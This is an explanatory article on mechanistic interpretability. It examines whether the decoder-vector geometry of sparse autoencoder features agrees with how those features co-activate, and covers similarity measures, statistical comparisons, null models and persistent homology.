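# Do a model's feature directions have the same structure as its features' firing patterns?

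## Decoder vectors, feature activations and the question of whether they match

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal states of a larger network, usually a language model, into parts that people can interpret, called features. Each feature has a fixed direction in the larger network's internal space and fires at particular points as that network reads text. Researchers can therefore arrange a set of features by how similar their directions are or by how often they fire together. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks produce their outputs, have not settled whether the two arrangements agree or what a disagreement would mean.

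### Hidden states, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token has a vector (a list of numbers) called its hidden state, which later layers use.

The individual entries of a hidden state are hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found that one of the 512 entries in a small language model's hidden states responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Most researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, which can combine many entries. In the classic example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender.

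The linear representation hypothesis generalises this. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write it as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

where $h(x)$ is the hidden state for input $x$, $\rho_j(x)$ is a number for some property of the input, such as whether it is in French or contains a dog, and $w_j$ is the direction for that property. The properties themselves can be very complicated functions of the text. Only the last step, from the properties to the hidden state, has to be linear.

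Researchers still dispute how true this is. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, on which every property a network uses has a linear direction, from a weak version, on which some do. The strong version has counterexamples, since the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. The weak version is close to unfalsifiable. Whether researchers find a linear direction also depends on which property they look for. In one case the survey describes, researchers fitted simple linear classifiers to the hidden states of a model trained on records of Othello games. The classifiers were only 62–75% accurate at telling black discs from white, but 99% accurate at telling "my" discs from "yours".

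A space of 512 dimensions has only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so a model that gave every feature its own perpendicular direction could store at most 512 features. Superposition is a proposed way around this limit, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can happen in a small network that compresses a list of ground-truth features (ones the experimenters chose and controlled) into a shorter vector and then tries to recover the list. With five features, two dimensions and inputs in which most features were active at once, the network stored the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When features were rarely active, it stored more than two, in directions that were not all perpendicular.

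The cost is interference, which is easiest to see in the formula for the recovered value of feature $i$:

$$\hat{x}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j + b_i\Big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum in the middle is the interference. Suppose the directions of two features have a dot product of 0.1 and only the second feature is active, with value 1. Interference then adds 0.1 to the readout of the first feature, which should be 0. A bias $b_i$ of −0.1 cancels this. This correction works as long as few features are active at once, because the total interference then stays small.

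On this account, a dot product between two directions increases the loss, so training should keep it small. The account doesn't explain why the directions for related concepts should lie near each other.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE is meant to undo superposition. It is trained on hidden states to find a large dictionary of directions such that each hidden state is a sum of only a few of them. The general technique is dictionary learning, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces to work by Olshausen and Field on natural images.

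The standard design has two steps, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write as

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is a hidden state. The first equation is the encoder. Each feature's encoder vector is one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$. The SAE takes the dot product of this row with the centred hidden state, adds a bias and sets the result to zero if it is negative. This gives the feature activation $f_i(x)$, which measures how strongly feature $i$ fires on that token. The second equation is the decoder. Each feature's decoder vector $d_i$ is one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a constant plus the sum of all the $d_i$, each multiplied by its activation.

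Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalizes bad reconstructions and the second penalizes activation, so training favors an SAE that rebuilds each hidden state from a few features. Without another constraint, the SAE could lower the second term and keep the same reconstructions by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to match. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, like Bricken and colleagues before them, prevent this by fixing every decoder vector at length 1.

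Sparsity also makes the problem solvable. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely had 4,096 features for hidden states of 512 entries, and others in the study had up to 131,072. Recovering 4,096 unknowns from 512 numbers normally has infinitely many solutions, but requiring nearly all the unknowns to be zero can reduce these to one, or close to it. The SAE in that study learned from 8 billion hidden states.

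Researchers use the word "feature" both for whatever the model represents and for the entries of an SAE's dictionary. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use it only for the dictionary entries, which are linear by construction and may or may not be interpretable. The distinction matters when asking whether feature directions and firing patterns match, because an SAE always describes a hidden state as a sum of directions, even where the model's own representation is a circle.

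### Two descriptions of one feature

Suppose a researcher runs a trained SAE over a corpus of a million tokens and records the activations in a table with one row per token and one column per feature. Most of the entries are zero. The decoder vector $d_i$ of feature $i$ describes what the feature adds to a hidden state when it fires, and its column shows when and how strongly it fires. Comparing the decoder vectors of different features gives the dictionary's decoder structure, and comparing their columns gives its co-activation structure.

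The definition of an SAE doesn't require features that are close in one structure to be close in the other, as an example with two features in two dimensions shows. Let the decoder vectors be $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$, which are quite similar, with a dot product of 0.8. Let the encoder vectors be $(1, -\tfrac{4}{3})$ and $(0, \tfrac{5}{3})$, with all biases at zero. The first encoder vector has a dot product of 1 with $d_1$ and 0 with $d_2$, and the second has the reverse. This SAE therefore recovers both activations exactly, whether the two features always fire together, never do, or fire independently.

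Training constrains the relationship between decoder vectors and firing patterns more than the definition does. If two features with perpendicular, unit-length decoder vectors always fired together at strength 1, they would add 2 to the sparsity penalty. A single feature pointing along their sum could produce the same reconstruction and add only about 1.41, so merging them would lower the loss. Training therefore connects the two structures to some extent, but researchers have to measure how strongly it does so in a real model.

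For any pair of features there are four possibilities. The examples in this table are illustrations, not measurements.

| | Fire together | Fire apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar decoder vectors** | A feature for dogs and a feature for young animals, both firing on "puppy" | A feature for "topology" in mathematics texts and one for "topology" in physics texts |
| **Dissimilar decoder vectors** | A feature for recipes and a feature for quantities, both firing on "200 grams" | A feature for Korean text and a feature for HTTP requests |

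In the two mismatched pairs, the topology features have similar vectors but fire separately, while the recipe features have dissimilar vectors but fire together.

The topology example comes from a list of project ideas by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, where it illustrates feature splitting. A small SAE might have one feature for topology, one for mathematics and one for physics. A larger SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by learning "topology in mathematics" and "topology in physics" instead, because fewer features then need to fire on each token. Both new features have to reconstruct the model's representation of topology, so their decoder vectors are probably similar. But the word normally occurs in one kind of text or the other, so the two features should rarely fire on the same token.

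Firing "together" can mean firing on the same token or within the same stretch of text, and a pair can change cells depending on which definition a researcher picks. Features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" would rarely fire on the same token but might often fire in the same paragraph. The cells also differ greatly in size. A dictionary of 4,096 features contains about 8.4 million pairs, and the great majority probably resemble the Korean and HTTP pair, since each feature fires on few tokens and unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. The two structures could therefore match on almost every pair but differ on most of the pairs of interest.

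### Where the question came from

In June 2024, Jake Mendel argued in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* that the placement of decoder vectors needs explaining. He starts from the idea that someone who understands a model's space of hidden states should be able to describe it in terms they understand, and that a listener should be able to build a working equivalent from the description alone. An SAE researcher who relied only on superposition would describe a list of features in plain words, say that each hidden state is a sum of the vectors of the relevant features, and add that the exact position of those vectors doesn't matter as long as they are nearly orthogonal.

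Mendel then assumes an ideal SAE, with perfect reconstruction and a precise description of every feature, and argues that the explanation still fails. Someone given this explanation could build a copy in which the same features fire on the same inputs but the vectors are in the wrong places. He thinks this copy would contain less information and be harder for a model to use. Providing the decoder matrix would fix the problem, but that would no more be an explanation than providing the model's weights.

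His best evidence is the circle of weekdays. Superposition doesn't explain why the days are in order, though it would not be very surprising for seven related features to have similar vectors. He also points to feature splitting and to two-dimensional maps of decoder vectors, which are highly organised where leftover noise should show no organisation. He guesses that researchers noticed circles first because they are easy to plot, and that much more structure of this kind remains to be found. A few striking examples show that placement sometimes carries information, but not how often.

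Mendel is unsure what sort of theory is needed. It might be a collection of special cases, an addition to superposition or a replacement for it. To motivate a replacement, he imagines a space in which every sentence has a position and distance measures difference in meaning. A sentence about blue boats would be near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about boats. An SAE might do well on this space by finding clusters, although the clusters would only be a by-product of how the space is organised.

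Mendel concedes that a more sophisticated researcher might also specify the correlations between features and treat all remaining detail as random. In the strongest reply to the post, a 2025 review, Adam Scherlis agrees that superposition alone cannot explain why similar features have similar vectors, but says Mendel's concession is "giving the entire game away", because the full set of correlations is nearly equivalent to the vectors themselves.

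If "correlations" means similarities between the vectors, he is right. If the decoder vectors are the columns of a matrix $D$, then $G = D^\top D$ is the table of all their dot products. Any other set of vectors in the same space with the same table must be $QD$, where $Q$ is a rotation or a reflection, so the table determines the arrangement apart from its orientation. For the seven days of the week, the 21 pairwise similarities are enough to recover the circle and the order of the days around it.

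But "correlations" could also mean correlations between firing records, and then the argument fails. The two-feature example above shows that a firing record can place no constraint on the angle between the vectors. Firing correlations would determine where the vectors lie only if models and SAEs placed vectors according to how features fire, which is the question at issue. Prieto and colleagues have since found a case where this happens, in a small network that learned which words occur together in Wikipedia text. Its vectors for the months formed a circle that mirrors the correlations in the text.

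Elhage and colleagues point out that applying an invertible matrix to a model's word vectors, and its inverse to the weights that read them, produces an identical model. Unlike rotations, most invertible matrices change the angles between vectors. If one transforms an SAE to match, its features fire on the same tokens as before, but the similarities between its decoder vectors change. A copy of the model with different angles could therefore work just as well, provided that its vectors were a linear transformation of the originals and the next weights compensated. This complicates Mendel's argument too, since the damage Mendel describes would occur only if the vectors were scrambled in a way that no linear transformation could undo. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations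 they treat as the same.

The complaint reached a wider audience in January 2025, when *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) listed among the field's unsolved problems that sparse dictionary learning "leaves feature geometry unexplained". BluelightAI, which makes software for analysing the shape of data, took this up early that year in a post titled *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability*, for which it built graphs of the SAE features of GPT-2 small. The post's closing list of questions for later work includes how the geometric structure of decoder vectors relates to that of feature activations on a corpus.

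"Geometric" structure here means the distances and angles between features. "Topological" structure, as Gunnar Carlsson explained in a comment on the post, is what stays the same under stretching and bending without tearing or gluing. A circle and an ellipse differ geometrically but are the same topologically. The digits 0 and 8 differ topologically because 0 has one loop and 8 has two.

Researchers have begun to use the two kinds of structure together. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry* describes a method that groups features by their firing patterns and then examines the shape that each group's decoder vectors span. The method assumes that features belonging to the same shape can be identified by how they fire.

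Features that often fire together can have dissimilar decoder vectors. BluelightAI asked whether this indicates "different pathways by which the model computes similar information", but did not test it. For instance, a model might detect French text once from its spelling and once from its common short words, and write the two results in different directions. A test would be needed because features can also fire together while carrying different information, as the recipe pair does because recipes are full of quantities.

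## Measuring similarity between vectors and between firing patterns

To find features that fire together but have dissimilar vectors, a researcher measures how similar each pair's decoder vectors are and how much the pair fires together. For a dictionary of $m$ features, each measure gives an $m \times m$ matrix. Computing the decoder matrix involves few choices, but computing the co-activation matrix involves several, and each can change which pairs look mismatched.

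### Cosines between decoder vectors

The usual measure of similarity between two decoder vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Dividing every decoder vector by its length and taking all the dot products gives the whole matrix. The matrix is symmetric and has ones on its diagonal, so the entries above the diagonal contain all the information. The code in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) computes this matrix, then averages the absolute values of those entries to get one number for the whole dictionary. Taking absolute values treats opposite vectors as similar. A comparison with firing patterns should keep the sign, because two features with opposite vectors partly cancel when they fire together.

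The matrix determines the arrangement of the unit vectors up to a rotation or reflection, by the argument about $G = D^\top D$ above. It omits only the original lengths of the decoder vectors. If training did not fix those lengths at 1, normalising a decoder vector changes the reconstruction unless the feature's activations change too. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, therefore multiply each feature's activations by the original length of its decoder vector. For example, a vector of length 2 with an activation of 3 becomes a vector of length 1 with an activation of 6.

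How large a cosine must be to stand out from chance depends on the dimension. Cosines between random directions in $n$ dimensions average 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. GPT-2 small has hidden states of 768 entries, so the standard deviation is about 0.036. Two directions with a cosine of 0.2 are 78 degrees apart, which is nearly perpendicular, but their cosine is more than five standard deviations above the average for random directions.

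Cosines take little compute because they need only the SAE's weights. For the same reason, they don't measure whether two features are active on the same tokens, as Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*. Firing depends on the encoder vectors and on the rule that selects the active features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how an SAE can learn exactly the right decoder vector for a feature that hardly ever fires, because the rule keeps selecting other features. The second matrix, which compares firing patterns, therefore requires running the model on text.

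### Thresholds and windows

The simplest rule is that a feature fires whenever its activation is above zero, but very weak activations may be noise. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) counted a feature of the language model Gemma-2-2b as firing only when its activation was above 1. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom used a cutoff of 1.5 for GPT-2 small. A single cutoff affects features unequally, since a cutoff of 1 removes a much larger share of the activations of a feature that peaks at 2 than of one that peaks at 50.

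BatchTopK SAEs need a threshold for another reason. They keep only the strongest activations across a batch of tokens, so whether a feature fires on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) removes this dependence by setting a separate threshold for each feature, calibrated on 5 million tokens to balance false alarms against misses.

The next choice is the window of text in which two features must both fire to count as firing together. Clarke and colleagues, like Levinson, used a single token. Li and colleagues used a block of 256 tokens. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a whole abstract of a scientific paper, the smallest unit available to them because their SAEs worked on embeddings that represent each abstract with a single vector.

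A longer window picks up shared subject matter, such as "Monday" and "Tuesday" in one paragraph, but it also makes every feature look more frequent. A feature that fires on 1% of tokens, independently each time, would appear in 92% of 256-token blocks, and one that fires on 0.1% of tokens would appear in 23%. Real features tend to fire in bursts, so they appear in fewer blocks than this. But when a feature does appear in nearly every block, its presence gives little information about which other features go with it.

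Special tokens can also create artefacts in co-activation counts. In Gemma-2-2b, Clarke and colleagues found strong co-activation on the token that marks the start of every text. This linked features that might have nothing else in common, so the researchers left special tokens out of the counts.

A co-activation matrix also depends on the corpus used to compute it, whereas a decoder matrix describes only the SAE. Suvorikova and colleagues trained several SAEs on a small model trained on children's stories and measured how strongly the features of one SAE fired with those of another. With the same SAEs, these similarities changed measurably between stories about animals and stories about family.

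### Five measures on one table of counts

Once a researcher has chosen a threshold and a window, four counts describe any pair of features $i$ and $j$. Both features fire in $m_{11}$ windows, only feature $i$ fires in $m_{10}$, only feature $j$ fires in $m_{01}$, and neither fires in $m_{00}$. Of the $n$ windows in total, feature $i$ fires in $n_i = m_{11} + m_{10}$ and feature $j$ fires in $n_j = m_{11} + m_{01}$.

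Suppose that in 100,000 single-token windows, feature $i$ fires 1,000 times, feature $j$ fires 500 times, and they fire together 300 times. Then $m_{11} = 300$, $m_{10} = 700$, $m_{01} = 200$ and $m_{00} = 98{,}800$. Li and colleagues compared five measures that use only counts like these.

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | $\dfrac{m_{11}}{m_{11}+m_{10}+m_{01}}$ | 300 / 1,200 = 0.25 |
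| Dice | $\dfrac{2m_{11}}{n_i+n_j}$ | 600 / 1,500 = 0.40 |
| Overlap | $\dfrac{m_{11}}{\min(n_i,n_j)}$ | 300 / 500 = 0.60 |
| Simple matching | $\dfrac{m_{11}+m_{00}}{n}$ | 99,100 / 100,000 = 0.991 |
| Phi | $\dfrac{m_{11}m_{00}-m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{n_i(n-n_i)\,n_j(n-n_j)}}$ | 29.5 million / 70.2 million = 0.42 |

Scores for the same pair range from 0.25 to 0.991. Four more pairs, also with 100,000 windows, show that the differences become more serious for very rare and very frequent features.

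| | Two rare features that never meet | Two frequent, independent features | A rare feature that fires only with a frequent one | Two very rare features that meet once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n_i$, $n_j$, $m_{11}$ | 10, 10, 0 | 80,000, 80,000, 64,000 | 10,000, 100, 100 | 2, 2, 1 |
| Jaccard | 0 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Dice | 0 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Overlap | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Simple matching | 0.9998 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.99998 |
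| Phi | −0.0001 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

Simple matching counts two features as agreeing on every token where neither fires. Most features don't fire on most tokens, so almost every pair of rare features scores near 1, even if the features are unrelated.

Jaccard and Dice ignore tokens on which neither feature fires. They rank pairs in the same order, because Dice equals $2J/(1+J)$, where $J$ is the Jaccard score. Choosing between them matters only for methods that use the sizes of the scores, such as some kinds of clustering. Both give high scores to pairs of frequent features that fire together by chance, and low scores to pairs in which a rare feature fires only when a frequent one does. Clarke and colleagues chose Jaccard partly for these low scores, because a few features in their data fired on very many tokens and would otherwise have appeared closely tied to every rarer feature whose tokens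 they also fired on.

With the overlap coefficient, by contrast, a rare feature scores 1 with any feature that fires whenever it does, even one that fires on nearly everything. That suits a search for hierarchies, such as a feature for beagles inside a feature for dogs. O'Neill and colleagues had a similar aim, but they divided the number of joint firings by the number of times one of the features fires, so the result depends on which feature is chosen. In the worked example, this gives 300/1,000 = 0.3 for the chance that $j$ fires when $i$ does, and 300/500 = 0.6 for the reverse. The overlap coefficient is the larger of the two.

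Phi is the ordinary correlation between two columns of zeros and ones, so it is zero when features fire independently. In the worked example independence would predict $1{,}000 \times 500 / 100{,}000 = 5$ joint firings, against 300 observed. Phi corrects for how often two features would meet by chance, but frequency still limits how high it can go. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the shares of windows in which the features fire, and $p_i$ is the larger, then phi is greatest when $j$ fires only alongside $i$. Its value is then

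$$\phi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_j(1-p_i)}{p_i(1-p_j)}}$$

If one feature fires on 10% of inputs and another on 0.1%, the phi coefficient between them can be at most 0.09. A search for pairs with phi above 0.3 would therefore miss this pair, even if the rare feature never fires without the frequent one. Dividing phi by its maximum removes this limit, but then rare features easily get high scores, as they do with the overlap coefficient.

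No similarity formula is reliable when counts are very small. Two features that each fire twice, and fire together once, have a phi of 0.5, which is higher than that of the pair in the worked example that fired together 300 times. Researchers usually set a minimum count to avoid this problem, but doing so excludes the rarest features from the study.

### Strength of firing and shared company

Yes-or-no counts discard how strongly each feature fires, which sometimes matters. Clarke and colleagues found a feature for "some of" and another for "all of" that fired together on intermediate phrases. The "some of" feature weakened and the "all of" feature strengthened as the text moved from "many of" towards "almost all of". A yes-or-no count would treat both ends of this range the same, because both features fire in each case.

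The standard alternative compares the activations themselves. Suvorikova and colleagues use

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the mean over tokens. This is the cosine between two columns of the activation table. The ordinary correlation coefficient subtracts each feature's mean first. That changes little for a feature that is silent on most tokens, because its mean is close to zero, but it matters for frequent features. Two features that fire on every token with unrelated strengths have a correlation of zero and a cosine well above zero.

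Neither version fully separates strength from timing. Suppose two features fire on the same four tokens and nowhere else in a large corpus, one with activations 1, 2, 3, 4 and the other with 4, 3, 2, 1. Their phi coefficient is 1. Their cosine is 20/30, or 0.67, and their correlation over the whole corpus is almost the same. But on the four tokens where they fire, their correlation is −1. To detect that one feature fires more strongly where the other fires more weakly, a researcher has to compute the correlation on the shared tokens alone.

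All these measures test whether two features fire together. Another option is to test whether they fire alongside the same other features. *Semantic Measures for the Comparison of Units of Language, Concepts or Instances* (2013), a survey, notes that similar words may never occur together, and describes methods that compare whole rows of the word co-occurrence matrix instead. The features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" may never fire on the same token, but both probably fire alongside features for dates and schedules.

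The choice of measure should matter for the feature families that O'Neill and colleagues found. In these families, a general parent feature fires with each of its specific children, but the children seldom fire with each other. The median ratio of parent–child to child–child co-activation was about 11 in their smallest astrophysics SAE, but only 2.4 in their smallest computer-science SAE. A direct measure would place siblings far apart, whereas comparing rows would place them closer together because they share a parent. If the siblings' decoder vectors are similar, their directions and firing patterns don't match under the direct measure, but they may match under the row comparison.

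### Where the two matrices meet

The reconstruction links decoder vectors to activations. Leaving out the decoder bias, it is $r(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$. Its squared length is its dot product with itself, and multiplying out the two sums gives

$$\|r(x)\|^2 = \sum_i \sum_j f_i(x)\, f_j(x)\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The decoder vectors are the same for every token, so taking the mean over the corpus affects only the activations:

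$$\mathbb{E}\|r\|^2 = \sum_i \sum_j (d_i \cdot d_j)\;\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]$$

Each term multiplies an entry of the decoder matrix by the matching entry of a co-activation matrix. With unit-length decoder vectors, Suvorikova and colleagues write it as

$$\mathbb{E}\|r\|^2 = \sum_i \mathbb{E}[f_i^2] + 2\sum_{i<j} \mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The first sum is what the features contribute separately. The second contains the cross terms, which come from features firing together.

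Suppose two features have unit decoder vectors with a dot product of 0.8, and each fires at strength 1 on half of all tokens. If they always fire together, the mean squared length of their combined contribution is $0.5 + 0.5 + 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 1.8$. If they never fire together, the cross term is zero and the mean is 1, whatever the dot product.

So the angle between two such features' vectors does not itself affect the reconstruction. Each vector only has to fit the tokens on which its own feature fires, as with the two "topology" features.

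A perpendicular pair that always fires together also contributes no cross term, because its dot product is zero. Neither kind of mismatch changes the mean squared length, so a researcher can't use it to detect them. The total is also a single number for millions of pairs, so it only weakly constrains individual pairs, even when the reconstruction is perfect.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that reconstruction can be exact even when two features share a decoder vector but never fire together, or have perpendicular vectors but identical activations. The first case can occur if one feature fires only on weak inputs and the other only on strong ones. The sparsity penalty discourages the second case but not the first, where only one of the two features fires at a time, even though a single dictionary entry could replace both.

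### Comparing the two matrices

Jakob Hansen of BluelightAI said that graphs built from decoder vectors look "a little different" from those built from feature correlations across a corpus. Quantifying how similar the graphs are requires a statistic, and the common ones measure different kinds of agreement.

The most direct method is to compute the rank correlation between the entries above the diagonal in one matrix and the corresponding entries in the other. A high value means that pairs of features with larger cosines tend to fire together more. The usual significance formula doesn't apply because the entries aren't independent. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, each feature appears in 4,095 pairs. Treating all 8.4 million pairs as independent would make a correlation of 0.001 look almost three standard deviations from zero.

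The Mantel test deals with this by shuffling features instead of pairs. It randomly reorders the features of one matrix, moving rows and columns together, and recomputes the correlation. Each shuffle preserves the internal structure of both matrices and breaks only the link between them. After 999 shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffled correlations at least as high as the real one.

Rank correlation has a weakness on sparse data. Most pairs may never fire together at all. For such a pair, phi reduces to

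$$\phi = -\sqrt{\frac{n_i n_j}{(n-n_i)(n-n_j)}}$$

which depends only on how often each feature fires. Over much of the matrix, a rank correlation with phi therefore compares cosines with frequencies. It can also stay near zero while the few hundred most strongly linked pairs agree perfectly, since they have so little weight among millions.

Comparing nearest neighbours emphasises those strong links. For each feature, this method counts how many of the ten others with the highest cosine are also among the ten with the highest phi. With 4,096 features, two random lists of ten would share 0.024 features on average, so even one shared neighbour is about 40 times the chance level. Li and colleagues used a related check that needs only the cosine list. They computed each feature's phi with its nearest neighbour by cosine, its second nearest and so on, and compared these values with its phi for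 a randomly chosen feature. Neighbour counts do not capture large-scale organisation. Code features could lie far from dialogue features in both matrices even if every feature had different close neighbours in each. Rare features are a problem here too, since a feature with only three partners has no meaningful list of ten.

Clustering tests the large scale. Li and colleagues divided the features into groups twice, using cosines the first time and a co-activation measure the second, and asked how well the group labels matched. They used adjusted mutual information:

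$$\mathrm{AMI} = \frac{I - \mathbb{E}[I]}{\bar{H} - \mathbb{E}[I]}$$

$I$ is the mutual information between the two sets of labels, which measures how much knowing a feature's label in one clustering reduces uncertainty about its label in the other. $\mathbb{E}[I]$ is the value expected by chance for clusters of the same sizes, and $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy of the two labellings. Identical clusterings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The score depends on the number of clusters. Clustering algorithms also return groups even when the data form a continuous cloud, so two nearly identical clouds could get a low score because the algorithm divided them in different places.

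Another approach is to predict one structure from the other. Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 80% of the features to predict a feature's co-activation cluster from its decoder vector, then tested it on the rest. They reported balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies for each cluster so that a classifier can't score well by always guessing the largest one. Prediction can succeed even when the cosines between decoder vectors barely match the co-activation structure. For example, if the clusters differ along only one direction out of thousands, a classifier can find that direction even though it hardly affects the cosine between any two vectors. High accuracy therefore shows that decoder vectors contain information about firing, but doesn't establish that the two structures are the same.

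### Which null model to use

Each of these statistics needs a baseline for what it would be if the structures were unrelated. For mutual information, Li and colleagues shuffled the labels of the cosine-based clusters. For prediction, they replaced the decoder vectors with random unit vectors and retrained the classifier. Both baselines test whether any relation exists. With thousands of features, even a slight relation easily passes this test, so the distance from the baseline in standard deviations mostly measures confidence that a relation exists rather than its strength.

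Random directions also make a poor baseline for the cosines themselves. Li and colleagues found that decoder vectors spread much further in some directions than in others, which can make typical cosines higher than they would be for evenly scattered vectors. Shuffling the real vectors among the features avoids this problem.

Neither baseline controls for how often features fire. Li and colleagues sorted the features of a Gemma-2-2b SAE by frequency and found that decoder vectors in the last third lay more along the main directions of variation in the hidden states. So frequency is related to direction, and it also affects every measure of co-activation above. Frequent features often fire together by chance. If they also had similar vectors for some unrelated reason, overlap scores and cosines would rise together, and a test with shuffled labels would show a match even if no feature's firing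 depended on any other's.

A frequency-matched null model would address this. It groups features by how often they fire and shuffles them only within each group. If the real agreement still exceeds the shuffled agreement, frequency can't easily explain the excess. Droste and colleagues take a similar precaution when looking for pairs of features that jointly predict a feature in the next layer. They first measure baseline frequencies so that a pair doesn't rank highly only because its features are common.

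Comparing two SAEs requires a different baseline, because training the same SAE again gives slightly different numbers. Levinson added a penalty meant to make decoder vectors less predictable from one another, and the mean absolute phi fell by 7.5%, from 0.00227 to about 0.0021. His t-test over roughly 209 million pairs gave $t = -53$, but the test treats the pairs as independent, so this greatly overstates the evidence. Retraining is a better check. Across four ordinary SAEs, the mean varied by only about 0.00001, far less than the drop of 0.00017. However, those four averaged 0.00215, and the drop from that average is only about 0.00005.

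The choice of text also adds uncertainty. Tokens from the same document tend to concern the same subject, so a million tokens provide far fewer than a million independent observations. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore resample whole documents and recompute all the similarities each time. In one of their simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time because a few rare documents had a large effect on the estimates. Rare features are especially prone to this problem because they may fire in only a handful of documents.

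## Turning similarities into shapes

The statistics above compare two matrices pair by pair or cluster by cluster. They can miss a ring of seven features, because a ring is a property of the whole arrangement. Topological data analysis is a set of methods for finding such shapes. Researchers can apply it to decoder vectors or to firing patterns, but the resulting shapes describe different objects.

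### From distances to loops

The simplest construction is a neighbour graph, in which each feature is a node and an edge joins any two features whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Suppose an SAE has one feature for each day of the week, with decoder vectors evenly spaced around a unit circle in calendar order. The cosine is then 0.62 between neighbouring days, −0.22 between days two apart and −0.90 between days three apart. A threshold of 0.5 gives a ring of seven edges, a threshold of 0.7 gives no edges, and a threshold of −0.5 gives the ring plus edges between days two apart.

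Persistent homology avoids this choice by using every threshold. It works with distances, which for unit vectors follow from the cosine:

$$\|d_i - d_j\| = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos(d_i, d_j)}$$

The three cosines above become distances of 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95. The most common construction, the Vietoris–Rips complex, starts with unconnected points and increases a distance $r$ from zero. It joins two points with an edge once they are within $r$ of each other, and fills in a triangle once all three of its edges are present. Larger groups fill in the same way. At each $r$, the method counts the separate pieces, the loops not filled by triangles, and the enclosed cavities.

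| Distance $r$ | Days joined | Pieces | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.87 | None | 7 | 0 |
| 0.87 to 1.56 | Neighbouring days | 1 | 1 |
| 1.56 to 1.95 | Days up to two apart | 1 | 1 |
| 1.95 and above | All days | 1 | 0 |

The third row shows why the triangles matter. With 14 edges among seven days, the graph alone has eight independent loops, but filled triangles such as Monday–Tuesday–Wednesday remove seven of them. The last loop remains because no triangle goes around the centre. The sides of such a triangle would have to span seven days in total, but each side can span at most two days, which gives only six. At 1.95 a side can span three days, so triangles such as Monday–Wednesday–Friday cover the centre and fill in the last loop.

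The loop therefore lasts from 0.87 to 1.95. Researchers usually treat long-lived loops as real structure and short-lived ones as noise. *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology*, which describes a project called PersLens, gives an example with 20 points scattered around a unit circle, where the loop lasts from 0.85 to 1.79. The loop appears only when $r$ is large enough to bridge the widest gap between neighbouring points, so with 20 uneven points it appears at only a slightly smaller $r$ than with seven even ones.

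Unrelated features can shorten a loop's life. Suppose the dictionary has one more feature, with a unit decoder vector perpendicular to the plane of the weekdays. Its distance from every day is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. At that distance it forms a filled triangle with each pair of neighbouring days, and the seven triangles cover the ring like the sides of a tent, so the loop closes at 1.41 instead of 1.95.

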